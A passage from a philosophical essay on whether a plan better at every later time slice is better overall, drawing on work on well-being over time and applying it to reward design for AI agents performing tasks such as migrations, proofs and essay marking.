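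Future Dominance also excludes the company's preference for matching date formats if each day's score depends only on that day's format, because A and B would each have to score higher than the other on day two. Adding the first day's format to the state removes the problem, as before. But with enough memory in the state, any whole-trajectory score can satisfy Future Dominance, so the principle is a substantial constraint only if we have an independent idea of what makes a time slice good.

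### The principle of temporal good

The philosopher John Broome's *principle of temporal good* applies to a whole life, not only the part still to come. According to the principle, if two lives last equally long, and one is at least as good for the person at every time and better at some times, that life is better. If the two are equally good at every time, they are equally good overall.

At the beginning of a plan there is no past, so the two principles agree. After that, they can differ only if later events affect how good an earlier time was. Suppose that on Wednesday morning, two days into the migration, the agent can abandon it, which gives the staff 2 units of use a day for the rest of the week, or continue, which gives them 1. Suppose also that completing the migration would make Monday and Tuesday count as better days. Future Dominance compares the options only from Wednesday onwards,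 so it favours abandoning. Broome's principle favours neither option, because continuing is better on the first two days and abandoning is better on the other three.

Future Dominance follows from Broome's principle of temporal good with one further assumption, that later events can't affect earlier slice scores. Plans with the same past events then also have the same past scores. Broome himself goes much further than dominance and concludes that the value of a life is the total of the well-being in it, as Moreno (2025) reports in *The (im)possibility of prudence*.

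### The case for it

Future Dominance is attractive partly because it doesn't require comparing scores at different times. Moreno lists such comparisons among the things a person must be able to do to balance well-being over a life, along with dividing the life into stages that each have a level of well-being and judging whole sequences of levels. If Monday were measured in hours of use and Friday in euros, a plan that was ahead on both days would still be ahead. The principle is therefore useful to people who disagree about discounting, since multiplying both plans' scores at a later time by the same positive discount factor doesn't change which plan is ahead at that time.

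Another argument for Future Dominance starts from the fact that nobody can change the past. Whatever happened before t happened under both plans, so only later times are left to compare. The argument also needs the claim that improving a later time, with no loss at any other, always improves the plan. Someone who subtracts twice the gap between the best and worst days from a plan's score can reject this claim. They can agree that the past is fixed and still prefer the plan that is worse on one later day and better on none.

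The principle also explains why people should ignore sunk costs, which are costs they can no longer recover. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen imagines that you paid $120 last week for a ticket to see a band called Televisionhead tonight. Now someone gives you a ticket to see The Fillers, whom you would much prefer, and nobody wants your first ticket. Going to Televisionhead wouldn't get your $120 back. Your evening is better with The Fillers, and presumably no later time is worse, so Future Dominance recommends The Fillers, however much the first ticket cost. But if you would feel terrible for days about wasting that ticket, those days are in the future and count like any others, so it may be that neither choice is better at every later time.

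Decision theory alone doesn't settle the case. As Kauppinen points out, you can coherently prefer using the ticket to see Televisionhead over seeing The Fillers and wasting the ticket. To call this preference mistaken, we need a claim about what is good for you, and Future Dominance supplies one.

Kauppinen's own principle also gives the right answer about the concert. It treats money or effort you have already spent as a sunk cost exactly when none of your present or future choices can noticeably change how worthwhile spending it was for you. Using the ticket wouldn't make buying it a noticeably better investment, so the principle implies that you should go to The Fillers. We therefore can't use the concert to tell which of the two principles is correct. They can disagree about a long project whose completion would redeem earlier efforts, and Kauppinen accepts that there can be such projects.

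Kauppinen rejects the textbook view that past events matter only through their effects on the future, a view Kauppinen calls the Principle of Future Exclusivity. Future Dominance doesn't imply this view. The company in the earlier example gives weight to the past, since it prefers one long outage on Tuesday to two short ones if there was already an outage on Monday. But it doesn't violate Future Dominance, because the long outage is worse on Tuesday and better on Wednesday. Conversely, someone could ignore the past and still violate Future Dominance by caring too much about having an even future. So Future Dominance might be true even if Future Exclusivity is false.

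### A better year in a worse life

The strongest direct challenge comes from cases where a person fares better for a while and their life seems worse for it. King (2018), in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, argues against a principle he calls CP, which says that if two possible lives are alike except for a period in which the person has more well-being in the first, the first life is better. This is the strict version of Future Dominance for plans that differ in a single period. The principle is modest because it doesn't say how much better the life gets, and it allows a life to improve in other ways. King finds that even philosophers who deny that a good life is a sum of good moments tend to take CP for granted.

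In his main example, Frances graduates in fine arts during a recession and can't support herself as an artist. In one life, she moves in with her parents and spends a comfortable, happy year researching how the weak economy affects people. In the other, she works two badly paid jobs and is exhausted and miserable. Either way, she produces excellent paintings about people struggling in a poor economy and wins recognition at the end of the year. From then on the two lives are the same: she has a career painting similar themes, dies fairly young, and never reflects on how she made those first paintings.

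Frances fares better during the year at home, so CP ranks that life higher. King thinks the life with the miserable year is better for her, because success that grows out of hardship suits her values and her work. He adds that she would have valued the hardship if she had thought about it. The example rules this out, because looking back with satisfaction would be another difference between the lives.

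King's other example is Wade, who stops to help a stranded motorist and drives away happy. In the alternative, a butterfly hits his windscreen and he doesn't notice the motorist. Years later, it comes out that a neighbour has sexually abused Wade's son. The neighbour is the motorist, though neither man ever realises it. King suggests that having helped the motorist makes Wade's life worse, despite the brief happiness. This is less persuasive than Frances's case. The help had no effect on the abuse, and it's easy to think the abuse is terrible for Wade without thinking it spoils an ordinary act of kindness.

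A defender of CP could object that Frances's lives differ in more than her well-being during one year, since her success may be more authentic if she painted poverty while living in it. King replies that this difference results from the differing year together with everything the two lives share. He compares CP to the principle that, all else equal, a more muscular man is more attractive. A man whose calves are five times as massive as they should be is still a counterexample, even though his calf-to-thigh ratio has also changed. If we excluded every difference in how one part relates to another, the principle would apply to almost nothing.

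The objection to CP and Future Dominance holds even if Frances's poverty, rather than her misery, improves her life. Both rank the lives by how well she fares during the year, no matter how the year's events differ.

The better defence is to deny that the miserable year was worse for her. Perhaps her later career makes that year go better for her than it seemed to at the time. King's argument therefore needs the premise that well-being at a time doesn't depend on later events. He supports it by pointing out that "We'll see in a few months" is a strange answer to "How was your day?" He admits that this won't persuade people who already think later events can affect present well-being, so for them he concludes only that CP is false if later events can't.

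This defence creates a serious problem for a planner. If the score for day one depends on what happens on day five, the planner can't compare two plans on day one without first specifying the rest of both. The slice scores would then contain judgements about the whole plan, whereas Future Dominance seemed obvious because the slices were independent.

Moreno accepts a much narrower principle, Egalitarian Dominance. Under this principle, if two equally long lives each stay at one level throughout, the life at the higher level is better. She thinks that rejecting it would come close to giving up the concept of prudence, meaning rational concern for one's own good over time. It's hard to disagree, but the principle doesn't apply to Frances's lives, which don't stay at one level, so one can accept it and still agree with King about Frances.

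### When dominance over times conflicts with dominance over people

A slice score may cover many people, as when the company adds up the use all its staff get in a day. We can then divide up the good a plan produces in more than one way. The philosopher Larry Temkin considers three dominance principles. Roughly, an outcome is better if it is better for every person (the first principle), at every place (the second) or at every time (the third). Each seems plausible, but Temkin shows that they conflict, so we can't accept all three.

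This can happen with an infinite population. Suppose there are immortal people numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first world, everyone starts out miserable, and on day n person n becomes happy for good. In the second, everyone starts out happy, and on day n person n becomes miserable for good. The first world is better for every person, since each has a finite number of bad days followed by endless good ones. But the second world is better on every day, since on any given day it has infinitely many happy people and finitely many miserable ones, while the first has the reverse.

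Comparing the worlds house by house can favor either one. If everybody stays in their own house, each house has the same history as its occupant, so the first world is better at every house. But suppose that on day n of the first world, the n happy people move into houses n + 1 to 2n, and the miserable people fill the others. Then every house has happy occupants on only finitely many days. If the n miserable people in the second world move in the same way, every house there has miserable occupants on only finitely many days, so the second world is better at every house.

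Temkin argues that people should take priority over times and places in some cases, and times over people in others. Infinite populations are an odd basis for judging the plans of a company's software agent. If there are finitely many people and days and we simply add everything up, dominance over people and dominance over times can't conflict, because the total is the same whether we add up the people or the days first. But they can conflict even in small, finite cases if we give extra weight to whoever is badly off at a given time.

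*Prioritarians* think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Timeslice prioritarians* go by how badly off the person is when they receive the benefit, not by how well their whole life goes. Andrić and Herlitz (2022) argue in *Prioritarianism, timeslices, and prudential value* that this view can count delayed gratification as making an outcome worse, even when the outcome is better for the person who waits and worse for nobody else.

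In the first table, the person can have a treat worth 4 extra units today, when they would otherwise be at 0, or one worth 5 extra units tomorrow, when they would otherwise be at 4. If the total determines what is good for them, they should wait, because waiting gives them 9 units and having the treat today gives them 8. But if we judge the outcome by adding the square roots of each day's units, waiting scores 3 and having the treat today scores 4. Waiting is then better for the only person affected but makes the outcome worse. Andrić and Herlitz conclude that such views violate Weak Pareto, which implies that in a world with just one person, whatever is better for that person is better.

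A timeslice prioritarian could reply that the square roots also measure what is good for the person. This removes the conflict but implies that waiting for the larger treat is imprudent. In *Timeslice Prioritarianism, Prudence, and Weak Pareto*, Cato and Hirose (2024) answer Andrić and Herlitz and call the properties that the objection relies on "purportedly uncontroversial".

With two people, the same weighting can make a plan better on every day but worse for everyone. If the two take turns, one has 9 today and 0 tomorrow, and the other has 0 today and 9 tomorrow. If they share, both have 4 on both days. Each person gets a total of 9 by taking turns and only 8 by sharing. But the square roots for each day add up to 3 if they take turns and 4 if they share.

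Future Dominance requires the planner to share if these daily sums are the slice scores. A planner that thinks each person's total is what matters should reject either these slice scores or the principle. In the case with one person, the principle does not rank the treats, because each is ahead on one day. Andrić and Herlitz's result is therefore not a counterexample to Future Dominance, but it does show that a rule can satisfy the principle and still get an ordinary question about prudence wrong.

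### Where the principle is silent

Most choices involve sacrificing well-being at one time for the sake of another. Moreno's example is a visit to the dentist. If you go, your well-being is −5 in the first period and 10 in the second. If you don't, it is 10 and then −50. The totals are 5 and −40, and going is better under almost any rule for balancing the two periods. But Future Dominance favors neither choice, because each is better in one period.

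The problem gets worse as the horizon grows. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides which plan is ahead at each later step. With five steps, the chance that the same plan is ahead at every one is 1 in 16. With twenty steps, it is 1 in 524,288. Real plans aren't this random, since a good decision often helps at many later steps, but the principle can't rank two plans if the otherwise better one is behind at even one step.

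If we treat the two periods at the dentist as a single slice, going is better at every time, so Future Dominance applies. But to score that slice we have to weigh −5 against 10, which requires the exchange rate that the principle was meant to avoid. How often the principle applies therefore depends partly on how finely we divide time, and widening the slices only moves the trade-offs into the slices' scores.

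Uncertainty raises a separate issue, because the principle as stated compares courses of events that are known in advance. (Timestep Dominance, a rule for agents that people can shut down, has a similar name but compares plans according to when the shutdown might come.)

### Plans of different lengths

If one plan ends on Wednesday and another on Friday, the longer plan's Thursday and Friday slices have no counterpart in the shorter one. We could give the missing slices a score of 0, but this assumes that having no slice is exactly as good as having one with a score of 0. When plans are the same length, where we set zero on the scale doesn't affect their ranking. For example, adding 5 to every slice score of two five-day plans adds 25 to both totals. If one plan lasts three days and the other five, the same change adds 15 to one total and 25 to the other, which can change the ranking.

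Moreno approaches this problem through population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and in their members' well-being. She treats a life as a population of *person-stages*, equal stretches of time that each have a level of well-being. The analogy is imperfect because stages come in an order, and a person who suffers at one stage can be compensated at a later one, whereas in a population one person may suffer and another benefit. But it helps us see what we miss when we consider only lives of equal length, which total and average well-being always rank the same way.

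Consider a short life with three stages at 30, and a long one with three stages at 31 followed by three at 10. A threshold rule, which philosophers call a *critical-level view*, subtracts a fixed amount γ from each stage before adding them up:

V = Σ (w_i − γ)

Here w_i is the well-being at stage i. Only stages above γ improve the life.

| Rule | Short: 30, 30, 30 | Long: 31, 31, 31, 10, 10, 10 | Better life |
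|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 90 | 123 | Long |
| Average | 30 | 20.5 | Short |
| Threshold of 5 | 75 | 93 | Long |
| Threshold of 20 | 30 | 3 | Short |

The threshold rule ranks the long life higher when γ is below 11 and the short life higher when γ is above 11. Future Dominance can't rank the two, even though the long life is better at every time while both last. Moreno also considers Dominance Addition, the principle that improving all of a life's existing stages and adding stages with positive well-being never makes the life worse. In this example, that principle rules out the average rule and the threshold rule with γ = 20.

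Each of these rules has awkward results. With a threshold of 20, four stages at 10 score −40, while a single stage at −10 scores −30, so a life that is bad throughout ranks above one that is good throughout. Moreno calls this the Masochistic Conclusion and finds it unacceptable. Averaging has a similar problem. Adding a stage at −4 to a life with one stage at −10 raises the average to −7, so the life ranks higher despite containing more suffering.

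The total avoids both results but allows a very long, barely good life to make up for anything. Three stages at 1,000 add up to 3,000. Three stages of agony at −1,000, followed by 2,001 stages at 3, add up to 3,003. One defense of this verdict is that the person who suffers also gets the compensation. Moreno suspects that we accept the verdict too easily because we value living longer, so she asks us to imagine that each stage lasts a million years, which makes even the short life very long. She finds the verdict repugnant then, though she grants that intuitions about such lengths of time may be unreliable.

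Moreno adapts a theorem that Gustaf Arrhenius proved about populations to show that no ranking can meet an obvious list of requirements for a rule without these costs. The ranking must be transitive and satisfy Egalitarian Dominance and Dominance Addition. It must never let one extra unit at one stage outweigh gains at any number of others, whether those gains raise worse stages to the level the first stage would fall to without that unit or raise stages from barely positive to very high. It also must not imply that enough barely good stages can always make a life with agony better than a shorter, excellent one.

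The proof is persuasive partly because its steps are small. The first step lowers one stage from 100 to 99 and compensates by raising enough other stages from 1 to 99. Later steps do the same for every other stage at 100, then lower stages from 99 to 98, and so on. Each step seems acceptable, but together they turn a life with some excellent stages and a great many barely good ones into an equally long life in which every stage is mediocre. By transitivity, the mediocre life must be at least as good as the original.

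One possible solution, which Moreno adapts from Nebel's proposal about populations, is a different kind of threshold that separates important from trivial well-being. A large enough lead in important well-being outweighs any amount of trivial well-being. But if the threshold is 50, a short life far above it can rank higher than an endless life at 49. The proposal also leaves some pairs of lives unranked.

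The arithmetic of the critical-level rule also applies to agents whose tasks vary in length. Designers sometimes subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at every step to make the agent finish sooner. If all runs have the same number of steps and there is no discounting, the penalty doesn't change which run scores higher. If the agent can affect when the run ends, the penalty works exactly like γ. With a penalty of 20 per step, ending the job at once with a result worth −10 scores higher than continuing with work worth 10 at each of four steps.

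## Goods that belong to no particular time

Future Dominance compares plans one time at a time, so it leaves out any *timeless goods*, meaning things that would make a plan better without making it better at any particular time. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any, mostly in debates about what makes a person's life go well.

### The counterexample

Suppose a novelist has ten years left to live. Under plan B, she gives up the novel she has been writing for half her life and takes easy magazine work, which makes each remaining year worth 6 to her. Under plan A, she finishes the novel. The work is hard and badly paid, so each year is worth only 5. Plan B is better in every year, and by 60 to 50 in total. But suppose finishing the novel is also a good worth 15 to her, though it doesn't make any of the ten years better. Plan A is then the better plan, with a total of 65, yet Future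 Dominance ranks plan B first.

A defender of the principle can deny that finishing the novel is good for her, that none of the ten years gets the benefit, or that the benefit outweighs the 10 she loses. The third claim looks the most vulnerable, because it assumes a common scale for timeless and dated goods. *Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) discusses the same worry about death. If an injury is bad because it makes certain days worse, while death is bad because it makes the life worse without making any day worse, it may be impossible to say which of a given injury and a given death is worse. Bramble measures both by their effect on the life as a whole.

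But the counterexample doesn't need a common scale. If both plans score 5 every year, each is at least as good as the other at every later time, so even the weak version of Future Dominance implies that they are equally good. Anyone who thinks that finishing the novel makes her life slightly better without making any remaining year better must reject this conclusion.

### Achievements

*The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* (Bramble, 2018) presents a thought experiment that counts against giving an achievement any date, even the natural one, the day of completion. It describes a world that contains everything on Earth exactly as it is now, but only for an instant, with nothing before or after. Nobody in that world has achieved anything, because nobody has caused anything. According to *internalism*, how well you are doing at a moment depends only on what exists at that moment. If that is right,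 achievement can't make any moment go better for you.

Bramble points out that someone who thinks achievement is good for people can count it directly towards the value of a life, without counting it towards the value of any moment. Achievement would then be a timeless good.

The thought experiment shows less about longer slices. A year is long enough to write a short story, so a one-year slice could contain that achievement, though not the novel. We could lengthen the slices until one could contain the novel, but that slice would cover half her life, leaving very little to compare under the principle.

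Someone who rejects internalism might date an achievement to the work that led to it. Ben Bradley, whom Bramble quotes, objects with the example of Kate, a pianist who gives up a pleasant September to practise for a concert at the end of the month. If the concert's success made September go well for her, it's hard to see what she sacrificed.

If we date an achievement to the day of its result, that day's score depends on earlier days. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Ellie plans an expedition to Peru in detail, raises the money and digs for two weeks until she has a complete brachiosaurus skeleton. Florence goes to Peru without a plan and falls asleep outside a bar, where a stray dog brings her one bone after another until she has a complete skeleton. Kauppinen thinks success matters more to Ellie's well-being than to Florence's because Ellie earned it. If so,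 we can't score the day Ellie completes the skeleton without knowing what she did before it.

Sometimes a good can't be assigned to any particular day. Kauppinen also describes Alex, who studies hard for an entrance exam and wins a place, and Bert, who studies hard and fails. Both die in accidents before hearing the results. Kauppinen judges that Alex's life went better in one respect, even if their experiences were the same. We can extend the example by having the examiners decide the morning after Alex dies. His success then comes when he has no time left for it to improve.

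### Desires that miss their objects

According to *desire satisfactionism*, you benefit when something you want happens, whether or not you find out. If you want it while it is happening, you benefit at that time. But you might want it only before it happens, or only afterwards.

*Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo, 2025) gives an example of each. At 21, Gary loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan one day. By 30 he no longer cares either way, and his employer sends him there for two years. Helen sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At 50 she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then, and she did.

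Gary's case matters more for Future Dominance, because someone choosing now can still satisfy a desire they no longer have. The table shows when the benefit occurs according to each view. Choo doesn't discuss Future Dominance, so the last column is an inference.

| View | When a lost desire benefits you if its object comes later | Future Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | When you had the desire | Fails, because the benefit is in the past |
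| Time of object | When the object occurs | Survives |
| Later of the two | When the object occurs | Survives |
| Fusion | At both times taken together, but at neither alone | Fails, because no later time gets the benefit |
| Concurrentism | Never | Survives |
| Choo's view | Never | Survives |
| Atemporalism | You benefit, but at no time | Fails, because the benefit is timeless |

Two of the views save the principle by dating Gary's benefit to his time in Japan, when he no longer wants to be there. This conflicts with the main attraction of desire satisfactionism, which is that nothing can be good for you if you are indifferent to it. Choo therefore accepts that you benefit at a time only if you have the relevant desire then. Choo also accepts that you can't benefit until all the conditions for the benefit have been met. At 21 Gary doesn't have what he wants, just as a lecturer whose tenure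 application will succeed next month doesn't have tenure now.

In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Donald Bruckner defends the view that a satisfied desire benefits you at the time you have the desire. As Choo reports the argument, a future event can make it true that your desire is satisfied now, just as a shooting may become a killing only when the victim dies some time later. Choo replies with the example of Eve, who in 2025 wants to be pregnant in 2026, and will be. If truths about the future were enough, her desire would already have been satisfied in 1999, since it was true then that she would have the desire and become pregnant. Choo challenges defenders of Bruckner's view to explain why the desire must be present but its object needn't be. They can answer with Choo's own requirement that a benefit must engage you when you receive it, which applies to the desire and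 not to its object.

Duncan Purves proposes that the benefit falls at the sum, or *fusion*, of the two times, just as a class can take place on Mondays and Fridays. Choo objects that if you enjoyed only the first half of a football match, you didn't enjoy yourself at the two halves combined. Similarly, if Gary wants something at 21, it doesn't follow that he wants it at 21 and 30 combined. Even if this objection fails, fusion doesn't help Future Dominance. If Gary makes his decision at 29, the combined time isn't a later time, because part of it is already over.

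Choo thinks you benefit at the time of the desire if its object came earlier, and not at all if its object comes later. So Helen benefits at 50 and Gary never does. Under concurrentism, which requires the desire and its object to coincide, Helen doesn't benefit either. Choo argues that distance in space doesn't stop events from being good or bad for us. For example, if your wife is unfaithful on the moon, this is bad for you in Singapore. He concludes that distance in time alone shouldn't stop them either.

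If Choo is right, lost desires are no counterexample to Future Dominance. But the argument depends heavily on the judgement that Gary gains nothing, and Choo admits that not everyone shares it. The judgement is also less convincing for desires that people have worked to satisfy. Kauppinen imagines that someone persuades a publisher to take your poems after you have given up trying to publish them, and thinks this is good for you in one way. Kauppinen agrees, though, that a wish you had at 11 to ride a rollercoaster on your fiftieth birthday counts for nothing if you now dread it.

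Choo also sets aside desires about a life as a whole, treating them as a different puzzle. For example, someone may want throughout their life never to betray a friend, but never betraying a friend doesn't happen on any particular day. Desires like this are the most likely to produce timeless goods, so an account that leaves them out can't show that no goods are timeless.

Choo considers the view that fulfilling a lost desire benefits us at no particular time, and objects that it would be odd for the benefit to have no date when the desire and its object both have one. This isn't very odd, since the match between the two halves of the records in the date-format example isn't a further event on either day. Choo's other objection, that living in Japan doesn't seem to benefit Gary at all, is more persuasive.

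### Changing what the past amounted to

A later act can also change the significance of an earlier event. Kauppinen describes Jerry, a lawyer who can work for a charity that helps immigrants or for one that helps young people in inner cities, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. He would be equally happy and successful at either, and would do equal good. But addiction nearly destroyed Jerry in his twenties, and if he works with the young people, he will use what he learned then. Kauppinen thinks this gives Jerry a self-interested reason to choose that job, even if a pill would make him forget his past.

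Kathy, a biologist, has spent nine years on a successful campaign to stop the use of a genetically modified corn that harms cattle. The company that sells the corn and a university each offer her a laboratory, and her future would go equally well at either. If she joins the company, she must give up her campaign, and the company's publicity will soon reverse everything she achieved. Kauppinen thinks selling out would be bad for her, even if neither she nor anyone around her remembered the campaign.

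Jerry's case is better evidence than Kathy's. Kathy's choice affects the cattle, so it's hard to be sure we are judging what is good for her and not what is right. Kauppinen replies that anyone whose choice had those effects would have the moral reason, and that Kathy has a further reason of her own. Jerry does the same amount of good either way, so we don't need to separate the two questions in his case.

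Since Jerry's two futures are equally good at every time, even the weak version of Future Dominance implies that his options are equally good for him. Kauppinen disagrees, arguing that people are agents who pursue aims over long periods, so what they do is better for them when it contributes to success in something worthwhile. Kauppinen calls this contribution *teleological significance*. Jerry's addiction contributed to nothing worthwhile at the time, but if he takes the job, it will have contributed to something worthwhile.

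On this account the good belongs to a particular time, because Jerry's choice makes his twenties better for him. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman describes a similar good that belongs to no particular time. In a passage that Bramble quotes, Velleman compares learning from a misfortune with reading an encyclopedia after one. The two lives may be equally good at every moment, but only learning from the misfortune redeems it, by giving it a place in the story of the life.

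If Velleman is right, Future Dominance and Broome's principle of temporal good are both false, since neither life is better than the other at any time. If Kauppinen is right, Future Dominance still fails, because Jerry's choice changes how good his past was, but Broome's principle can survive.

To show how this could happen without backward causation, Kauppinen borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, even someone who knew everything then going on couldn't have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because that depended on what happened later. The example shows that later events can affect the significance of earlier ones, but concluding that they can also affect how well someone was doing requires Kauppinen's further claim that well-being depends on significance. Velleman rejects that claim about well-being at a time, observing that nobody says a hard childhood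 was less bad because the child's hopes later came true. Agreeing with Velleman doesn't help a defender of Future Dominance, though, because he denies that the good belongs to the past without placing it in the future.

Future Dominance is compatible with giving weight to the past, so some of Kauppinen's cases against the Principle of Future Exclusivity don't count against it. For example, Sally, an architecture student, can accept either a prize for her work on rococo buildings or a modernist prize that the judges offer her for reasons unrelated to that work. Kauppinen thinks the prize she earned is better for her. This is consistent with Future Dominance if the score for the day she accepts the prize can take her earlier work into account. Jerry's case still conflicts with Future Dominance, because a later event is supposed to improve an earlier time.

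If someone abandons promising work on solar cells to join a cult that fills a lake with rubbish, Kauppinen thinks it would be better for them to finish the solar cells, because that project is more worthwhile, not because it is older. Between equally worthwhile projects, the present one normally takes priority, since our plans can guide us only if we don't keep swapping them. The past therefore gets less weight than one might fear, and conflicts with Future Dominance are rarer, but Jerry's case is still one.

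### If only pleasure and pain count

The quickest way to defend Future Dominance is to accept *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for anyone in themselves. Pleasures occur at times, so if hedonism is true, there are no timeless goods.

Bramble argues that even pleasures don't fit into moments. Suppose the shortest possible pleasure lasts one second, and a life lasts one minute. If we divide the minute into sixty separate seconds, a pleasure that starts halfway through one second and ends halfway through the next belongs to neither. If we instead count every one-second stretch, there are infinitely many, and we count the same pleasure over and over. This is a serious problem for adding up moments but a small one for comparing days, because few pleasures continue from one day into the next.

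The bigger problem with hedonism is that it implies that Alex's life went no better than Bert's and that Jerry has no reason to prefer one job to the other. Someone who accepts both conclusions can keep the principle without a special theory about when goods occur.

### Basic goods that are longer than a slice

Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, proposes that times and lives both get their value from *basic goods*, such as an episode of pleasure or an instance of knowledge, rather than from each other. In the simplest version, a time's value is the sum of the basic goods that occur at it, and a life's value is the sum of the basic goods in it. This avoids counting anything twice. If Connie and Tatjana are each happy to degree 10, their combined happiness is worth 20, but we don't add that 20 to the two 10s to get 40.

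Some people care about how the parts of a life fit together, and Bradley accommodates them by allowing a basic good to last a long time. This has a consequence for Future Dominance that Bradley doesn't draw. Suppose Finish contains six basic goods: a day's use of the database on each of five days, worth 1 each, and the migration itself, which takes all five days and is worth 8. The week contains all six and is worth 13, but each day contains only one complete basic good and is worth 1, and Patch is still better on every day.

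Bradley's proposal therefore doesn't rescue the principle unless all basic goods are short, as they are for a hedonist. It does make timeless goods less mysterious. The migration has a beginning and an end, and it is timeless only in that it doesn't fit inside any slice we chose.

### If nobody fares well or badly at a time

Bramble goes further and argues that only whole lives go well or badly, so there is no such thing as how well someone is doing at a particular time. Genuine well-being matters in itself and gives us reasons to act, which is why we speak only metaphorically when we say that a newly serviced car is doing well. Bramble argues that only lifetime well-being matters in this way, so only it is genuine.

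One of his arguments is that people would have far too much well-being if each second's well-being mattered in addition to that of the whole life, since a life of 80 years contains about 2.5 billion seconds. Bradley answers that this is double counting, which basic goods avoid.

Another of Bramble's arguments resembles the novelist's choice. Someone near the end of life could be much more comfortable if they took a drug they have opposed for most of their life. Bramble thinks that if refusing gives them the better life, it is in their interest to refuse, however much comfort the drug would bring. In *The Normative Significance of Temporal Well-Being*, Rosati (2021) replies that most people would refuse because comfort matters less to them than the commitments that give their lives meaning. The conflict would then be between two kinds of good, not between the good of a period and the good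 of a life. Her explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help Future Dominance unless keeping the commitment also makes some later time better.

Bramble also responds to people who think we should simply choose the best future. In a case of Derek Parfit's, you wake up in hospital and don't know whether you had severe pain yesterday or will have mild pain tomorrow. Most people hope they had the severe pain yesterday. David Boonin asks what you would hope for if the patient were your son, who either suffered 1,000 units of pain yesterday or will suffer 100 tomorrow. Boonin expects you to hope for the 100, and Bramble concludes that we ignore past pain only when we are biased about our own. Boonin's example supports counting the past when we judge a life. But it doesn't support timeless goods or redemption, because both pains have dates and nobody in the example can change how bad yesterday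 was.

If Bramble is right, Future Dominance has no slice scores to compare. Rosati finds this hard to accept, because she thinks we can see that Frederick Douglass's early years in slavery were bad for him without asking how they affected the rest of his life. She also doubts that we would be indifferent between his life and one without those years, even if the two were equally good overall. Bramble can reply that we see at once that such years make a life worse, and that it's hard to imagine the two lives being equally good. Rosati also argues that immortal people would have no lifetime in the relevant sense, so on Bramble's view nothing could be good or bad for them. This is less convincing, because we might be able to judge an endless life as a whole.

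The legal scholar Matthew Adler's account of well-being gives a less radical reason to doubt scores for moments. He measures well-being by the preferences that well-informed people would have between complete life histories. These preferences rank lives, but they don't automatically give a number for each day. Unless the preferences are separable over time, no set of daily numbers will add up to the right ranking.

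Bradley thinks he and Bramble are closer than they seem. Bramble allows us to say that a stubbed toe was bad for you on Tuesday, if we mean that it caused pain on Tuesday that made your life worse. Bradley replies that we can then define well-being at a time as the contribution that the events of that time make to a person's life.

### What it costs to give every good a date

Bradley's definition again gives Future Dominance something to compare. But an event's contribution to a life may depend on the rest of that life, as the contribution of Jerry's addiction does if the addiction can be redeemed. A defender of the principle must decide how much of this dependence to include in a slice's score.

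Suppose we can assign any good to whatever later date we like. We could then count the 15 for the finished novel in the novelist's last year, so that plan A scores 20 that year, plan B scores 6, and plan B is no longer ahead throughout. Any whole-trajectory score can then satisfy Future Dominance, as it can with a state that records enough of the past, so the principle rules nothing out. We also lose the reason for using it, because we have to know which plan is better before we can fill in the scores.

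The alternative is to decide in advance which time each good belongs to, for example by accepting internalism. This makes Future Dominance a substantive claim, but the counterexamples still apply because achievement and redemption depend on how different times are related.

A compromise would let a slice's score depend on the past but not on the future. This restriction alone is too weak, because Bowling and colleagues' recipe for turning any whole-trajectory score into step scores looks only at the past. We would also need a rule for when each kind of good occurs, perhaps on the day its last condition is met. Jerry's redemption might then fall on the day he first uses his experience to help someone. That day would go better for Jerry than an outwardly identical day would for a colleague with no such past, even if neither felt any difference. Some people will accept that, but it is less obvious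 than Future Dominance seemed.

A defender could also fall back on a narrower principle that applies only when the two plans don't differ in timeless goods or in how good they make the past. This principle still supports choosing The Fillers over Televisionhead. But a planner can't apply it using slice scores alone, because the planner must first check whether those scores leave out anything that matters.

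### Proofs, commitments and marks

These philosophers write about people's lives, so applying their cases to an AI agent's tasks is an inference. It relies only on the structure of the cases, in which something valuable depends on how several steps are related. The value is to the people who set the task, so the inference doesn't assume that the agent has any well-being.

The correctness of a proof can easily be assigned to a particular time, even though it seems timeless. Suppose an agent spends five days on a proof. If it checks each intermediate result, it will have written fewer results by the end of each day than if it is careless, but one false result can make the careless proof worthless. Correctness depends on every line, and on day five every line is in the finished file, where a proof checker can test it. The designer can therefore score day five by whether the file contains a correct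 proof, without looking at how the agent produced it. The careless plan then scores lower on day five, so Future Dominance doesn't recommend it.

A kept commitment is harder to date. Suppose the agent has promised not to open the payroll records during the migration, although opening them would speed up its work. If it breaks the promise, the designer can subtract 8 on the day of the breach, provided the state records the promise. But the agent keeps the promise only by leaving the records closed on all five days, so no single day is the date of keeping it. Without discounting, subtracting 8 for a breach ranks the plans the same way as adding 8 for keeping the promise. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, a first breach on day one lowers the plan's score by 8 and a first breach on day five lowers it by about 5.2, although the promise covered both days equally.

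Even-handedness can conflict with Future Dominance more directly. Suppose an agent marks scholarship essays over ten days, and after day five it discovers that all its marks have been 10 points too high. It has no time to re-mark the early essays. If it corrects the error from day six, every later mark will be more accurate, but if it doesn't, every essay will get the same extra 10 points and the essays will still be ranked correctly.

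| Essay | Deserved mark | Fault corrected from day six | Fault left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked on day two | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Marked on day eight | 75 | 75 | 85 |

If the slice score is the accuracy of each day's marks, Future Dominance favours the correction, and the weaker essay scores 80 while the better one scores 75.

If the agent awards the scholarship on day ten, the designer can count the mistake on that day, since the award goes to the wrong student. But if the agent only sends each student a mark, and nobody ever compares the marks, the agent has still treated the two students unequally. That inequality depends on day two and day eight together. A score for day eight can reflect it only by penalising an accurate mark because of an inaccurate one six days earlier.

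## Whether order matters, and how people judge sequences

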